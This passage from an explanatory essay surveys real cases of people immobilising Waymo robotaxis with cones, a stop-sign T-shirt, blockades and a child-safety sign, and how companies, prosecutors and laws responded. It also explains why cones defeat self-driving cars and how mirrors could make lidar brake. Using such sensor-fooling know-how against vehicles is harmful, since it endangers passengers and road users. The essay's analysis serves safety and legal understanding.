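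The protest did not achieve its main aim. In August regulators let both companies expand, as Wyoming Public Media (2023) reported.

A cone on the bonnet is not quite a passive physical trick, because someone has to touch the car. The later cases include cones standing on the road around the car, which do count as passive.

### A stop sign on a shirt

In 2024 Jason B. Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, filmed Waymo cars stopping for a stop sign printed on his T-shirt. He first stepped out from behind parked cars, and viewers objected that the car might have stopped because he seemed about to walk into the road. Carr repeated the trick from the pavement, and a car stopped again, according to Carscoops. At night the cars stopped only sometimes, perhaps because the shirt reflects less light than a real sign.

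Carr suspected that the software mistook him for a road worker holding up a stop sign. If so, stopping was reasonable, because drivers have to obey a road worker's stop sign even where there is no permanent one. Waymo did not immediately respond to Carscoops' request for comment.

This was an informal test on real robotaxis, but Carr repeated it from the pavement, which makes it better evidence than most viral clips. He would also have needed to stand in the same place several times in a plain shirt to find out how often the cars stopped for him anyway. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the system mistook the shirt for a real traffic signal. A program wrote that description, which is more definite than the videos justify.

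A person can keep a robotaxi from moving by standing in front of it, even without a sign. In 404 Media's *Men Harassed a Woman in a Driverless Waymo*, a passenger called Amina said that a man stood in front of her car at a red light while he and another man pestered her. The car would not move, and its screen displayed a message that help was coming. The men later returned and blocked it for a few more minutes. After they left, the car did not drive on until she had contacted support. Her account is the clearest reported case of a car staying stopped after the obstacle had gone, and it shows that such a stop can endanger the person inside.

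### Quiet streets in Santa Monica and Atlanta

In Santa Monica, California, some neighbours of two sites where Waymo charged its robotaxis overnight blocked the cars because the beeping and flashing lights disturbed their sleep. They stood in the cars' way and put out cones, a practice known as "stacking the Waymos", according to The Independent. Staff called the police several times, but no one was arrested, and Waymo failed to get a restraining order against one resident. The blockades are well documented, but no account suggests that they confused the software, which only had to detect that the way was blocked.

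The neighbours' complaint also reached the courts. On 27 July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from operating the two sites between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. while the city's nuisance case continued, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). The city's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) reports that by 14 August an appeal court had suspended the order without deciding who was right, so Waymo could resume work at night.

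In May 2026 residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, complained that empty Waymos kept driving in, turning round and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven in the morning. Parents worried about children waiting for the school bus. One resident placed a Step2Kid in the road, a plastic sign meant to slow drivers near children. It kept the cars out of the turning circle, and the neighbour said eight Waymos were stuck at one point trying to turn round.

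The count of eight cars comes from that one unnamed neighbour. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, citing CBS News, gives "a dozen or more". Residents' videos leave little doubt that the cars gathered there, but WSB-TV's own crew saw only one Waymo, with a person in the driver's seat. Waymo said it had "already addressed this routing behavior" and did not mention the sign.

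The sign probably worked because it was a physical obstacle, regardless of what was printed on it. It stood in the carriageway of a narrow street, so a car's planning software would have marked the space as occupied. The cars behind then added to the obstruction. Another object, such as a bin, might have had the same effect, but nobody tested one.

### Cones and eggs in Denver

The best-confirmed case of cones trapping robotaxis began in September 2026, when Waymo started carrying passengers in Denver. A man with a beard and a ponytail has repeatedly pulled his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, placed cones around the Waymo and thrown eggs at it. A Waymo investigator told police the company had recorded about 30 such incidents, according to Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*. Sometimes the man leaves the cones behind and the car stays boxed in.

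This is close to what Torchinsky had joked about, and in this case the operator itself supplied the count. But the Corolla stops the car, and the cones only keep it from leaving. The reports don't include how long the cones stayed or who removed them.

The man's motive is unknown. His car belongs to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, which competes with Waymo. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, takes this as a hint that he resents driverless taxis. The article first says that Waymos treat cones as marking a no-go area and later that cones block their cameras, but only the first explanation fits cones standing on the ground.

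### Why cones recur and painted rings do not

A cone can stop a driverless car without deceiving its sensors. Cameras, lidar and radar can all detect it, so sensor fusion gives the car more reason to stop. Cones also have an official meaning, and a car that drove through a row of them might end up in a trench or among road workers. People are even harder for the planning software to ignore. By contrast, a painted ring works only if the software reads the lines in a particular way, and a mirror needs the right angle and something to reflect.

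Cones are also more convenient than painted rings. They are found all over a city, take seconds to place and can be removed, which suits protesters who want a photograph without getting a criminal record. Painting a ring takes longer and leaves a mark on the road. The San Francisco video, which reached millions of people, also showed opponents of robotaxis what to try. Phoenix New Times' list of twelve pranks included cones, false road stripes, the salt circle and ordering a crowd of robotaxis to one address. Cones caught on, and Hoodline (2025) reported that pranksters summoned a crowd of Waymos near San Francisco's Coit Tower in October 2025. No comparable report exists for the stripes or the circle.

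However, the record is biased toward tricks with visible effects. A bystander can film a cone and a stationary car in one shot, which makes the connection obvious. If a mirror made a robotaxi brake for a second, as in the simulations by Bouferroum and colleagues, a witness would notice only a jerky stop, and even the person who placed the mirror might not be sure of the cause. Confirming it would require the operator's unpublished logs. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that mirrors and painted rings are not a common prank, but weaker evidence that neither has ever affected a car on the road.

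### What companies, police and prosecutors did

Companies have mostly responded to these incidents by calling the police. After the Chandler attacks, Waymo gave officers photographs and videos and told its drivers to report anything that made them feel unsafe, according to KTAR's *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area*. In 2023 Waymo called coning vandalism and promised to notify law enforcement of any unsafe interference (Stumpf, 2023, *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*). The Atlanta fix is the only change to the cars' behaviour that a company announced in any of these cases, and it affected where the cars drove, not how they responded to a sign.

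Changing the software to deal with cones could create new dangers. A car that learned to push past them would be dangerous at real road works, and one that reversed away from every cone could hit someone behind it. Faster help from remote staff would be safer, but they can't move a car that has no free path.

Whether placing a cone is a crime depends largely on damage. SFist relayed TechCrunch's objection that vandalism means damaging property, and a cone set gently on a bonnet does no damage. In August 2025 San Francisco prosecutors charged a man with vandalism over four incidents involving Waymos, but the case is no precedent for charging someone who only places a cone. In one incident he allegedly dived onto the bonnet and put a cone on the roof sensors. He also allegedly damaged tyres, a mirror and a sensor, and caved in a windscreen while a passenger was in the car, according to the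 San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). Three of the four counts allege damage of more than $400.

Denver prosecutors first treated the egging of Waymo's robotaxis as a civil matter because the cars were undamaged, although Waymo wanted charges in seven cases. The company puts its losses at about $2,000. Jalopnik and Tangermann give that as the total, but *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, Head Topics' summary of other press reports, gives $800 per incident for cleaning, or up to $2,000 with labour and lost time. It also reports that Jason Dunn, a former US attorney for Colorado, thinks such costs probably amount to criminal mischief.

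The prosecutors later said they were collecting evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to stop the man. Stumpf wrote in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that it was still unclear on 3 December 2026 whether police could charge him.

In Colorado, knowingly throwing any object or substance at a vehicle is a civil infraction, according to Justia's *2022 Colorado Code* (2022). This covers the eggs but not the cones that keep the car from leaving, because he sets those down on the road rather than throwing them.

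### Laws on road markings and interference

Using paint is easier to prosecute than using a cone, because many laws protect the road as well as the car. California's Vehicle Code prohibits placing an unofficial marking or sign on or in view of a highway if it imitates an official one or is meant to direct traffic. Many other states have a similar rule. A painted ring meant to look like a no-entry marking would fit that description even if no car obeyed it. On private land, such as many car parks, the owner's property rights would matter more.

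In England and Wales, the Highways Act 1980 makes it an offence to paint a mark on the surface of a highway without permission or a reasonable excuse. The Act less clearly covers loose salt, because it refers to marks that someone paints, inscribes or affixes. Wilfully obstructing a highway is a separate offence, which would cover many uses of cones.

Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person commits a serious offence by intentionally putting something on a road, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A mirror may not meet this test, because few passers-by would guess that it can make a car brake. But the court must also take account of what the accused knew, so someone who had read the lidar research and placed a mirror to make cars brake would have a weaker defence.

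The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, concluded in a 2022 joint report that existing offences already covered much of the interference with automated vehicles. They recommended clarifying that the offence of tampering with a vehicle extends to an automated car's sensors and software, and adding a more serious offence for interference that kills or seriously injures someone. A roadside mirror doesn't touch the sensors or software, so the tampering offence would fit poorly, and prosecutors would more naturally rely on the offence of causing danger.

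The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed that report, deals mainly with the companies. The government can authorise a car for self-driving only if it is satisfied that the car can drive safely and legally without human control or monitoring. A company then takes responsibility for how the car drives, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys on which nobody inside is responsible for the car. The company would still have to explain a dangerous response to a prank, even though the prankster may have broken the law.

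### A safety problem or a cyberattack

Engineers divide such risks between two sets of rules. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor works poorly on wet roads. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning predictable behaviour the manufacturer did not intend. The usual example is a driver who stops watching the road because driver assistance seems to be working. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

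A stranger who paints false markings to trick a car does not fit neatly into either category, but the conditions the stranger imitates fall under ISO 21448. Worn or contradictory lines, puddles and glass façades occur without anyone intending harm, and engineers have to make the car safe around them. It is also predictable that a child will stand in front of a robotaxi for fun, and the car has to stop regardless of the child's motive.

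UN Regulation 155, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to manage cyber threats to their vehicles before they can get approval to sell them in countries that apply it. The United States does not apply it. Most of the threats the regulation lists involve software, data or communications, but one is the physical manipulation of what a sensor measures, for instance by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A mirror that corrupts a lidar's point cloud works similarly, but a cone does not, because the sensors measure it correctly.

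The choice of category affects how seriously a company takes a rare error. Suppose a chance reflection makes a robotaxi brake for nothing once in a million miles. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, by Stumpf's figure, so it would make about four such stops, scattered over many cities. If someone recreated the reflection with a mirror at a bend that 50 robotaxis pass in an hour, the number one neighbour counted in Atlanta, there could be 50 stops in that hour. An engineer might accept the fault based on its natural frequency alone, but to allow for an attacker, they would have to ask how easily a person could reproduce it.
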